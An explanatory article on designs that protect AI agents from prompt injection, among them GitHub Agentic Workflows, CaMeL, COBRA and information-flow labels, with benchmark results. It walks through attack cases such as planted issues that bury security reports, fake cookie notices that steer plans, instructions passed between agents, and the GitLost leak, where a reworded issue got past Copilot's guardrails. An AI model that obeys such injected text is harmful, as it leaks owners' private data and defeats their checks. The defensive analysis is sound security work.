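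The agent then runs in a container, an isolated environment on the job's machine, with a token that can only read from GitHub. It needs credentials to call a model and use tools. GitHub keeps those credentials in other containers that forward the agent's requests, so the agent can use the model without holding the key. A firewall limits the agent to a list of internet domains.

GitHub allows two exceptions to the rule against write permissions. One lets the workflow pay for Copilot's models through its built-in token. The other lets it request a short-lived token that proves the workflow's identity to an outside cloud provider. Neither lets the workflow change the repository. But a cloud account that accepts the identity token may give whoever holds it broad access, so an audit should count the second exception as a privilege.

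To label an issue, the agent calls a tool named `add_labels`. The tool checks the request against a schema, which is a formal description of the permitted fields, and adds a line to a file without applying the label. If a request breaks a rule the tool enforces, the agent receives an error explaining why and can try again. At the end of the agent's job, a program searches the output for the exact value of each secret the workflow refers to and masks any it finds. The job then uploads the file to GitHub's storage, where later jobs collect it. GitHub's draft specification forbids sending these requests any other way, such as over a network connection or through a shared folder.

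A separate threat-detection job reads the file next. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that this job is on by default whenever a workflow can request changes. The job gives another AI agent the requests, any proposed code and the original instructions, and asks it to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. This agent has no write permission and can only return a pass or a fail. A fail normally stops the workflow before anything changes.

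GitHub also specifies a more lenient "warn" mode, in which the system posts comments the detector has flagged but adds a visible caution. The system drops flagged labels, perhaps because a label has nowhere to put a caution. It also drops flagged requests to close an issue or merge code. It turns a flagged change to an existing pull request into a new pull request, so that someone can review it separately.

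The last job has permission to write, and it contains no model. It treats each request in a fixed order:

1. It checks the request against the schema again.
2. It counts the requests of each type and rejects all those of a type that exceeds its limit.
3. It cleans the text.
4. It removes links and images from outside the permitted domains, if the maintainers have listed any.
5. It checks that any other repository named in the request is on a permitted list.
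6. It resolves references to other issues.
7. It asks GitHub to make the change.

If any of the first six steps fails, that request stops. The job repeats checks that the agent's own tool has already made because an attacker who controls the agent might be able to write to the file directly. In that case, only the job's checks protect the repository.

The default limits are fairly tight. GitHub allows one comment per run and five calls to the labelling tool, with up to ten labels in each. By default, a label or comment goes to the issue that started the run. The program takes that issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, so the model can't choose a different one. Maintainers can instead let the agent name any issue, but an attacker who has hijacked the agent could then label or comment on any issue in the tracker.

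The separation depends on the program's code as well as its token. The same GitHub permission covers labels, comments and new issues, so the token would not prevent a faulty program from turning a label request into something else. Testing the separation therefore has to include searching for such faults.

Most of these checks are deterministic, meaning that fixed code gives the same result for the same input. An attacker's input can't change the rules in that code, but the code checks only for problems its programmers anticipated. The detector can catch problems that no rule covers, though an attacker may be able to fool it.

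| Check | Carried out by | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | Fixed code | Any permitted value, right or wrong |
| Number of requests | Fixed code | The full allowance, again in every run |
| Target of the change | Fixed code | A bad choice, where the model is allowed to choose |
| Masking of secrets | Fixed code, by exact match | A secret in any altered form |
| Cleaning of text and links | Fixed code | False statements, and harmful advice inside a code block |
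| Threat detection | A model | Anything that deceives the second model as well |

The gap in the cleaning is deliberate, because developers constantly quote code to one another and a filter that altered it would spoil many legitimate comments. A comment may also contain up to 65,536 characters, ten mentions of other users and, by default, 50 links. At seven bits a character, the text alone can carry more than 450,000 bits, compared with 27 for the three narrow fields. So the checks restrict labels far more tightly than comments, even though both go through the same sequence.

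The detector is the least certain part. It reads text that a hijacked agent may have written to fool it, and it normally runs on the same AI model as the agent, so a trick that worked on the agent could well work on the detector. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such detectors make attacks harder, since the attacker has to fool two systems, but cannot guarantee protection. Maintainers can find their worst case by assuming that the detector passes everything and working out what the remaining checks would allow.

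### A valid label can still be wrong

Suppose someone reports a real security flaw in a public issue. The recommender labels the report "question", gives it low priority and calls it a duplicate of an older issue. All three values are on the program's lists, so the program applies them. Maintainers who work through the high-priority issues first may not read the report for weeks, and anyone else who has noticed the flaw can exploit it in the meantime.

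GitHub's specification lists this kind of failure among its remaining risks, as "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" that stays within the configured limits. It recommends monitoring and periodic review.

The person who wrote the security report is honest, so an attacker needs another way to get text to the recommender. The obvious way is through the search for duplicates, which can return an older issue that the attacker planted with instructions about how to treat later reports. A comment on the new report might work if the assistant reads comments. The reporter could also paste in the attacker's text by accident, as part of an error log.

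Beurer-Kellner and colleagues often ask whether an attacker could have got the same result without an injection. An injection that makes the model label a file as an invoice achieves no more than a real invoice would. An applicant who uses an injection to move their CV up the ranking could have done the same by describing a better candidate. They consider the remaining influence tolerable in these cases, provided the CV cannot also push other candidates down.

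Comparing an injection to a lie is useful, but it makes the defence look slightly stronger than it is. An injection can take less effort than a convincing lie and leave less evidence. If a candidate invents ten years of experience, an employer can check the claim, but hidden text might raise the score of a CV that looks unremarkable to everyone who reads it. The distinction between raising one's own item and lowering someone else's is more robust. A stranger who exaggerates the urgency of their own bug gains about as much as they might from an impatient comment, while one who buries another person's security report has gained a power that ordinary users of the tracker do not have.

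Maintainers can remove much of that power by separating the inputs, as the invoice assistant does. One model call sets the labels and priority from the new issue alone. Other calls each compare the new issue with a single older one and return only whether they match. A planted issue can still cause a false match, but it cannot affect the labels or priority. If the program only links possible duplicates and never closes them, a false match wastes some of a maintainer's time, but the report stays visible.

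The program can also let the assistant raise an issue's priority but not lower it. Every new issue might start at normal priority, so an attacker could cause false alarms but could not lower the priority of a real report. This works well for a small project, but less well for one that receives hundreds of issues a day, where enough false alarms will hide a real report as effectively as a low priority would.

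A crude rule that doesn't use a model can also help. For example, the program could send every issue that contains the word "vulnerability" to a maintainer, regardless of the recommendation. An attacker who planted text elsewhere can't remove that word from an honest person's report. The rule would miss reports that use different words and catch many that aren't urgent, but the attacker wouldn't control those mistakes. In GitHub's preview mode, the program lists the changes it would make without making them, which lets maintainers see how often such rules would be needed before they let the assistant act.

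### When the actor is also a model

The triage program is simple because a label needs no further judgement once it has passed the checks. Some actions do need judgement, and a developer may be tempted to give that job to a second model. ConductorOne, which sells software for managing access to an organisation's systems, describes such a design in *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*. This is the vendor's own account and gives no test results.

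The company's agents handle employees' access requests. Quarantined agents read the free-text parts, such as the reason for the request, and have no tools for approving anything. Privileged agents approve, deny or reassign the request using a short, fixed list of tools, and never receive the original text. A quarantined agent usually turns the text into one option from a set list, but sometimes it writes a summary that leaves out anything resembling a command. If an employee writes that a request is critical and needs immediate approval, the quarantined agent should therefore record the urgency and ignore the demand.

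An attacker who controls ConductorOne's quarantined agent can still use its output to influence the privileged agent, a model that can grant access. ConductorOne says the quarantined agent has "nowhere to go" even if an attacker controls it completely, which is a fair description of its tools but overlooks its output. If the output is an option from a list, the attacker can choose a false one but can't give the privileged agent new instructions. If it is a summary, the attacker controls the agent that is supposed to remove commands, so the summary could carry an injection to the privileged agent. GitHub's final job can't be hijacked this way because it contains no model, but it will still apply a wrong label if it receives one.

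The stakes also differ. A wrong label wastes time and occasionally does much more harm, while ConductorOne itself says that a single bad approval can expose an entire environment. When an agent fails to complete a task, ConductorOne's system passes it to a human within a set time. But an agent deceived into approving a request has completed its task, so this safeguard would not necessarily catch the mistake.

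An access system can check requests against facts that a triage program doesn't have. ConductorOne gives the example of a customer adding this instruction: "Never approve access for contractors to production infrastructure." Its design puts the instruction in the privileged agent's prompt, where the model will usually follow it. But an employer normally has records of who is a contractor and which systems are in production, and the person requesting access didn't write them. A fixed program could check both records and refuse such requests every time, regardless of the summary, leaving the model to advise only on cases the rules don't settle.

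## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

The triage assistant makes only one decision about each issue, but many tasks take several steps, and the right step often depends on what the assistant found earlier. If a model reads a stranger's text partway through a task and then chooses what to do next, the stranger can influence every later step. Designers can prevent this by making the model choose all the steps before it reads anything untrusted.

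The simplest version is plan-then-execute. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's calendar to a colleague. The model writes a plan to read the calendar and then email that colleague, and the software runs only those two steps. A calendar invitation from a stranger could contain a hidden order to delete the user's files, but the plan has no step that deletes anything. The stranger could still change the text of the email, because the model writes it after reading the invitation. The assistant also can't add a step when the calendar contains something unexpected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such limits and say that their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

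### Two models and a controller

A plan-then-execute agent can use the same model for planning and reading. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The planner, which he calls the privileged LLM, receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes it could go rogue at any moment. A controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

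The planner never sees that data. When a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it in a named variable. The planner then requests a summary of that variable. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary in a second variable and tells the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then tells the controller to show the user the second variable. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it can't make the planner call another tool, because the planner sees only the variables' names, not their contents.

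Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model chooses a category from a fixed list. The controller can then check the answer and pass it to the planner, much as the triage program accepts only listed labels.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection. The planner also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text exposes the planner to it. The quarantined model's output could still persuade the user to copy private data to an attacker's website.

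### How CaMeL handles a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a March 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, identifies another weakness. Willison (2025) explains the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner isn't allowed to read the notes, so it has to get both values from the quarantined model. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the document then goes to the wrong person even though the planner chose the right steps.

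The paper's answer is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. It keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a program that runs code one step at a time and can check each step. The planner writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified program for Bob's document might look like this:

```
notes    = get_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
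address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=Email)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter fetches the notes and gives them to the quarantined model, which must return the address in a valid email format. This requirement keeps out sentences and commands, but an attacker's email address also meets it.

The interpreter also gives every value two tags, one recording its sources and the other its permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values also carries their sources, so the source tag on `address` shows that it came from the notes through the quarantined model. The reader tag on `document` lists who may read that file.

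Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. In Willison's example, the policy for sending email allows any recipient whose address is already trusted. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

Tags show where an address came from, but not whether it belongs to Bob. His real address came from the same notes as the attacker's false one, so a policy based only on sources would stop both emails. The policy also needs information from outside the notes, such as the user's contact list or the document's list of readers.

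Suppose Bob himself altered the notes to name a file of salaries. A policy that checks whether the recipient is in the contact list would allow sending him the file, because his address is there. A policy that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the file would block it, because Bob isn't. Neither policy would stop the wrong document from being sent if the notes named one Bob may already read.

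CaMeL also improves privacy. The company that runs the planner never sees the notes, and the quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own machine may be good enough. The main burden is that somebody has to write and update the policies, which the CaMeL paper lists among its limitations. Willison says that relying on ordinary users to think about policies makes him deeply nervous.

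### What is guaranteed

CaMeL provides control-flow integrity without any policies. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as the planner fixing which function calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Untrusted text can't add an action to the plan because the planner finishes before the system reads any of that text, and the interpreter runs only the program the planner wrote.

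Data-flow integrity is a stronger property. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that untrusted data can neither influence which branch of a plan runs nor set the security-critical arguments of an action. CaMeL protects arguments only as far as its policies do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines security relative to a particular set of policies. If that set is empty, only control-flow integrity remains, so a buyer considering a product that uses CaMeL still needs to ask which policies it enforces.

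The table applies this to hidden text in the meeting notes.

| What the hidden text attempts | With control-flow integrity alone | With suitable policies as well |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's files | Impossible, because the plan contains no such call | Impossible |
| Replace Bob's address | Possible | The interpreter refuses or asks the user |
| Name a different document | Possible | The interpreter refuses if Bob may not read it |
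| Give a false answer that selects another planned branch | Possible | Possible unless an action on that branch breaks a policy |
| Mislead the user in a summary | Possible | Possible, since the user is allowed to read the summary |

Control-flow integrity is also more useful when the tools are narrow. A plan with the single step "run the shell command given in the issue" satisfies the definition, even though the attacker chooses the command. The same problem arises with any tool whose effect depends mostly on its argument.

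### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, introduced a benchmark that researchers commonly use to test these designs. An agent uses 70 tools to work with simulated email, messaging, banking and travel accounts. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. It also has a set of attackers' goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider; the original paper lists 27, while Peters-Gill and colleagues count 35. The tools run in a sandbox, so researchers can check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

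The CaMeL paper states that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other teams support this as a claim about security more than as a claim that CaMeL completes nearly every task.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. They gave CaMeL no policies, so they tested only control-flow integrity. Giving each agent its own CaMeL interpreter reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average over five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

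These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts that aren't adapted to the system being tested. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the test can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed attacks often make defences look much stronger than they are, although some designs that restrict an agent's actions still protected it when the attacks adapted.

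Nikolaou and colleagues measured task completion by running CaMeL with its policies on all 97 tasks, without any attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49. In 22 others, the planner's program didn't do what the user had asked. CaMeL's policies blocked another 17, although every request was legitimate. They also accounted for most of the remaining nine failures. A deployed system could complete more tasks by asking the user about blocked calls instead of refusing them, but it would interrupt the user more often.

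Nikolaou and colleagues did not report how the same model performs without CaMeL, so their result doesn't show how much of the shortfall CaMeL caused. Peters-Gill and colleagues made that comparison on a different benchmark, in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment. CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

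### Steering an approved plan

Suppose the maintainers in the triage example want their assistant to close duplicate issues as well as find them. The planner writes a program that closes a new issue with a link to an older one if the quarantined model matches the two, and otherwise sets labels and a priority. An attacker files an issue with hidden text that makes the quarantined model match someone else's later issue to it, and the program closes that person's legitimate report. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the maintainers approved every action in the plan.

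Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. AgentDojo shows little of it, because its tasks need few decisions about untrusted data. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, and about four fifths of the branches depended only on values inside the plan.

Computer-use agents need many more branches in their plans. They operate applications by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes, and they normally look again after every step. A planner that never sees the screen has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. Foerster and colleagues built such a system on CaMeL. A quarantined vision model first describes the screen. Another quarantined model checks the description for a condition, such as a visible cookie notice, and returns true or false. The interpreter uses that answer to select a branch. The average plan had 41.1 tool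 calls and 39.7 branches, and a typical run left about half of the plan's steps unused.

The system worked better than one might expect of a planner that can't see the screen. It was tested on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete when it saw the screen. The isolated version completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 when allowed five attempts. The choice of planner affected the results much more than the choice of vision model.

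The system was also easy to steer. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the vision model located the fake button, the interpreter clicked it, and the browser opened the attacker's site.

They then tried two defences. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It stopped the attack in simple banners, where the code identified the frame as an advertisement, but failed against banners that could disguise the frame. The other used a second model to check the first, but that model couldn't reliably catch fake notices without also rejecting many real ones. A separate attack, which made small changes to an advertisement's pixels, got past both defences even at their strictest settings.

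This is a serious objection to relying on control-flow integrity alone, but it does not show that CaMeL's policies fail. Foerster and colleagues left the policies out because a policy can check almost nothing about a click. A call to `send_email` includes the recipient, but the same click might dismiss a notice or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. They also assumed an attacker who knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. Such an attacker can exploit a routine that appears in nearly every plan by making the vision model misread the screen once, whereas steering a planned bank transfer might take several coordinated misreadings.

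### Limiting what each branch can do

The effect of a click may not be clear from the click itself, but it is usually clear from the request that the browser then sends to the website. COBRA, the defence that Zingrillo and colleagues propose, therefore checks requests instead of clicks. Its planner writes a branching program as before, then specifies which websites, operations and values each branch may use. It does both before the system reads anything untrusted. Proxies, programs that sit between the agent and the network, block any request that exceeds the current branch's limits. When the program moves to another branch, the old permissions expire.

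The planner relies on a sitemap, which here means a list of a site's operations and the fields each one takes. The user must approve the list, and COBRA stops if the list later changes. COBRA applies the same checks to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. If a task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA prompts the user for it before the task starts.

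Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks and 199 attack cases to test this, and none of the attacks succeeded against COBRA. On the 74 cases that other agents could also run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary computer-use agent and 89.5% against the earlier isolated design. For each group of attacks, the researchers also switched off the part of COBRA that the group targeted, and between 55% and 100% of the attacks in the group then succeeded. The protection therefore seems to come from the parts they credit. COBRA wrongly blocked four of 138 honest runs.

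The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at the time, so the result of zero successful attacks does not cover an attacker who stays within those limits. COBRA lets an untrusted value select a branch as long as the value and the resulting request satisfy the plan's limits. This is weaker than the paper's own definition of data-flow integrity, under which untrusted data may not influence the choice of branch.

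For example, a user might ask an agent to buy an item if it costs at most $50. If the shop's checkout request lists only item numbers, the proxy has no price to check, so COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a review may display a false one. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that COBRA also can't judge the meaning of free text, detect what a compromised server does behind a normal-looking call, or control programs that write to the disk or send email without using the web.

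COBRA's protection on the web depends heavily on sitemaps. The researchers tested it on WASP, a benchmark that includes attacks on GitLab, a code-hosting site. In one example, the user wants to comment on an issue, and hidden text tells the agent to add a deploy key, a credential that gives an outsider access to a repository. Both requests go to the same site. Without a sitemap, COBRA stopped the five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 that stayed on the same site succeeded. With sitemaps, it stopped all 19. Two more attacks depended on the wording of comments the user had permitted, which COBRA isn't designed to check.

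Few sites publish such a list, and some may not want to. The team also wrote a program that explores a site and drafts a sitemap, but the drafts included every necessary operation for only about 70% of the tasks the team checked.

COBRA also completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent with the same model. In a version of OSWorld that includes MCP tools, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 tasks on its own and 38.8% when it filled both of COBRA's roles, with up to five attempts at each task.

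Sitemaps would not protect the maintainers who let their assistant close duplicates. COBRA could ensure that the program closes only the new issue, in the right repository, but it couldn't verify the quarantined model's report of a match. Like a list of permitted labels, a branching plan is safe only if its owners would accept any option an attacker might choose from it. This is another reason to link duplicates instead of closing them.

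### Checking every path before the plan runs

CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time, while the program is running. The policies can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as that every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. A policy may also block a call after the agent has done most of a long task.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL, checks the plan before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every move between those points. A model checker, which is a program that searches such maps exhaustively, then tests rules written in temporal logic. One of their rules for a security team is:

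**AG**(isolate_host ⇒ approval_requested)

**AG** means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any path on which the agent disconnects a computer from the network without first requesting approval. If the checker finds such a path, CaMeLoT sends a description of it to the planner, which rewrites the program.

This helps against branch steering because CaMeLoT ignores branch conditions and assumes the program might take any branch. If the plan passes the check for a rule, the rule holds whichever branch an attacker selects, provided the translation is correct and the tools work as described. The maintainers could require a maintainer's approval before an issue is closed on any path, and they would know whether the plan follows this rule before the assistant reads any issues. An attacker could still choose among paths that all satisfy the rules.

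The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result illustrates what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often it would matter. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who has access to a file when the program opens it, so CaMeL still has to check those policies during the run. When CaMeLoT can't classify a value, it treats the value as untrusted, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

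### When agents give each other instructions

Some systems divide work among several agents, one of which calls the others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that running CaMeL inside every agent does not protect the whole system. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The orchestrator gets the records from a database agent, uses its quarantined model to summarise them, and calls a notification agent to send the summary.

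An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator both treat the records as untrusted, and their plans don't change. But the orchestrator includes the summary of the records in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its planner reads the attacker's words and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering. It accounted for every attack that succeeded in their tests when each agent ran CaMeL separately.

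As with the shell command, the call to the notification agent was in the orchestrator's plan, but its effect depended on text the attacker had influenced. The researchers' solution, Multi-CaMeL, divides each call between agents into two parts. The first is a message with instructions for the receiving agent's planner, and the interpreter refuses any call whose message depends on a tool's output. The second contains all other values, which are passed as variables with their tags attached, and the receiving planner never sees their contents. An attacker can still steer the system along a branch that one of the planners wrote, but can't add a new one. Because the tags stay attached, the receiving agent can apply the same policies to a value as the agent that first obtained it.

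Multi-CaMeL stopped all the remaining attacks on all five models in the divided version of AgentDojo. On the industrial benchmark, it lowered task completion by an average of 3.2 points more than running CaMeL separately in each agent did. The guarantee covers systems in which each agent takes instructions from only one other agent. Agents that share a memory or write to each other freely would need additional rules.

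The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter tags every value correctly, and Peters-Gill and colleagues report a case where it doesn't. A program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable can keep its trusted tag, even though the sender determined its value by leaving the word out. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of CaMeL's interpreter and has the same fault, so a value influenced by an attacker could still enter a message that the next planner treats as trusted.

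## Keeping private data out of permitted actions

A fixed plan or a short list of permitted requests limits which actions an attacker can cause, but not what information those actions carry. If a model can read private data and the actor publishes text the model wrote, an attacker can get the data out through a permitted action. Taking write permission away from the model doesn't prevent this.

In the triage example, the recommender can read only public issues, so its replies can't reveal private data. Suppose the maintainers later let it read the organisation's private repositories so that it can use internal documentation to answer questions. The program would still post one comment per run, on the issue that started the run, but a stranger could now try to get the internal documentation into that comment. In July 2026 Noma Security, a company that sells security software for AI agents,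 demonstrated an attack of this kind and named it GitLost.

### What happened in GitLost

Noma targeted a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, in which an agent files requests and a separate job with no model carries them out. GitHub had opened the system to public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) lists the relevant settings. The workflow started whenever an issue was assigned, and the agent read the issue's title and body. The agent could request that a comment be posted in reply, and it could read other repositories in the same organisation, both public and private.

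The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a follow-up from a vice president of sales who had just met a customer. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow without anyone's approval. The agent followed the instructions in the issue and fetched the README file, a repository's introductory document, from one public and one private repository. The system then posted the contents of both as a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read them. An outside attacker would have needed only the ability to open an issue.

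According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Copilot's built-in guardrails blocked the instruction when it appeared by itself, but the model followed it after a small rewording made it look like part of a task already under way.

GitHub's default checks on requests would have found little wrong with the comment. It was in the right form, was the only one in the run, and went to the issue that had started the run. The masking program looks for exact copies of the workflow's credentials, which an ordinary README doesn't contain. The rule fixing the comment's destination normally stops a hijacked agent from commenting elsewhere, but here it sent the data to the attacker's own issue.

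Noma used its own repositories, so the demonstration exposed only a test file. In a real organisation, the same settings would have exposed any private file the agent could read.

The GitHub tool that Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta had already failed in a similar way, in an attack he credits to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). In GitHub's newer system, the agent could no longer submit changes itself, but private data could still leak through text that another job published.

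### Product flaw or misconfiguration

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents it the same way. Expert Insights puts more of the blame on an "over-permissioned workflow" and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass through wording.

GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* gives some support to the second view. It explains that the agent's tools can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and that an owner must authorise access to other private repositories. Somebody therefore has to create the dangerous combination, as Noma's researchers did in their test.

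GitHub has said little in public. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that the company did not respond to The Register, a technology news site, although it knew that Noma planned to publish. Noma had suggested adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so when the article appeared.

Ordinary code can block the publication of private data if the system records where the data came from. The Next Web also says the flaw has no fix in code, which is fair for the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions but not for the leak.

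Both sides have a point, because the owner gave the agent more access than it needed for public issues, and the product had no effective check to keep private data out of the public comment. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi blames a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. It is easy to miss because each setting looks reasonable on its own. An agent may need to read several repositories to understand a project, and a public project normally answers its users in public.

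InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* summarises Noma's advice, which includes cutting permissions to the minimum and limiting what agents can disclose publicly. Cutting read access is the surest remedy where the task allows it, since a model can't reveal a file it never receives. The article also quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who advises companies to assume that a single well-crafted issue could make public anything an agent can read in a private repository. That assumption is sensible for an agent that reads strangers' text and publishes replies, but too pessimistic for one whose output stays inside the company. Information-flow control can distinguish the two cases automatically.

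### Labels and the rules for moving data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the data moves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on the method from 1976. A secrecy label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records how much its source is trusted. CaMeL's tags for readers and sources do the same job.

In the simplest version, data is labeled either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. Secret data may not move to a public place, and untrusted data may not go where trusted data is required. Moves in the opposite direction are allowed. A value computed from several others takes the stricter label in each respect, so a summary of a public page and a secret file is secret, and a summary of a trusted page and a stranger's email is untrusted.

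Two values can't distinguish one private repository from another, so GitHub uses sets of tags. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, gives rules for reading and writing that compare these sets. In the table, *S* is a set of secrecy tags, *I* is a set of integrity tags, and ⊆ means that every tag in the left set is also in the right set.

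| Operation | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a resource | *S*(resource) ⊆ *S*(agent) | *I*(agent) ⊆ *I*(resource) |
| Agent writes to a resource | *S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(resource) | *I*(resource) ⊆ *I*(agent) |

An agent may read only data that it is cleared to see and that meets its minimum level of trust. It may write only to a destination that is cleared for every secret the agent is cleared for, and whose required level of trust is no higher than the agent's.

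Noma's private repository was called `testlocal`. Suppose its README carries the secrecy tag `testlocal` and the integrity tag `approved`, and the attacker's public issue carries no tags. The agent may read the private repository, so the agent's secrecy label must contain `testlocal`. Suppose also that the agent accepts text from anyone, so its set of required integrity tags is empty, written ∅.

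| Step in GitLost | Secrecy comparison | Integrity comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the attacker's issue | ∅ ⊆ {testlocal}: true | ∅ ⊆ ∅: true | Allowed |
| Read the private README | {testlocal} ⊆ {testlocal}: true | ∅ ⊆ {approved}: true | Allowed |
| Comment on the public issue | {testlocal} ⊆ ∅: false | ∅ ⊆ ∅: true | Refused |

The secrecy rule for writing blocks the comment by comparing the labels, so it doesn't have to detect an injection or judge whether the README is sensitive. Translating or encoding the file wouldn't help the attacker either, because the rule doesn't check the text.

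An integrity rule could stop the attack earlier. If the agent required the tag `approved`, the attacker's issue would fail the check for reading and the model would never see it. But the assistant could then no longer sort strangers' issues, and without the secrecy rule it could still publish private data by mistake while answering a colleague.

However, the secrecy rule stops an agent cleared for the private repository `testlocal` from commenting on a public issue, even if the agent has not opened that repository during the run. Owners would have to split the work between one agent that reads private files and another that writes in public.

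The rule must also cover tools that seem only to read, because an agent can send private data out in the address of a web page it requests. GitHub therefore counts its web-fetching and browser tools as places an agent can write to.

### How FIDES spreads labels and hides values

An agent's label can also change during a run. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) proposes FIDES, a planner that updates its labels as it works, which is called dynamic taint-tracking. Each tool result has its own labels, and when a result enters the planner's context, the context takes on the stricter of the old and new labels. Everything the planner writes from then on carries the context's labels, including the arguments of later tool calls. Nobody can reliably tell which sentences in the context influenced a particular output, so the system has to assume that all of them did.

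With labels that change this way, the agent in GitLost could have commented publicly until it opened the private README. Its context would then have been labeled secret, and a policy could have blocked any public comment.

The drawback is that labels can only become stricter. If the planner reads one email from a stranger, its context becomes untrusted for the rest of the run, and a policy that requires trusted input for important actions will block all of them. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding values in variables, as Willison's two-model design does, so that the planner's context stays trusted.

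Unlike CaMeL, FIDES hides information selectively, so its planner can read trusted results and use them to choose the next step. For example, a user might ask an assistant to forward a customer's email to whichever colleague is on duty. The planner could read the name in the company's rota, which only staff can edit, and forward the email as a variable, so the choice of recipient would depend only on trusted data. If the planner had to read the email before choosing a recipient, the choice would be untrusted, and a policy might have to block the action or require the user's approval.

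Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo and report that it performed a wide range of tasks securely "with a modest loss in utility" compared with unprotected agents. As with CaMeL, its security depends on the policies.

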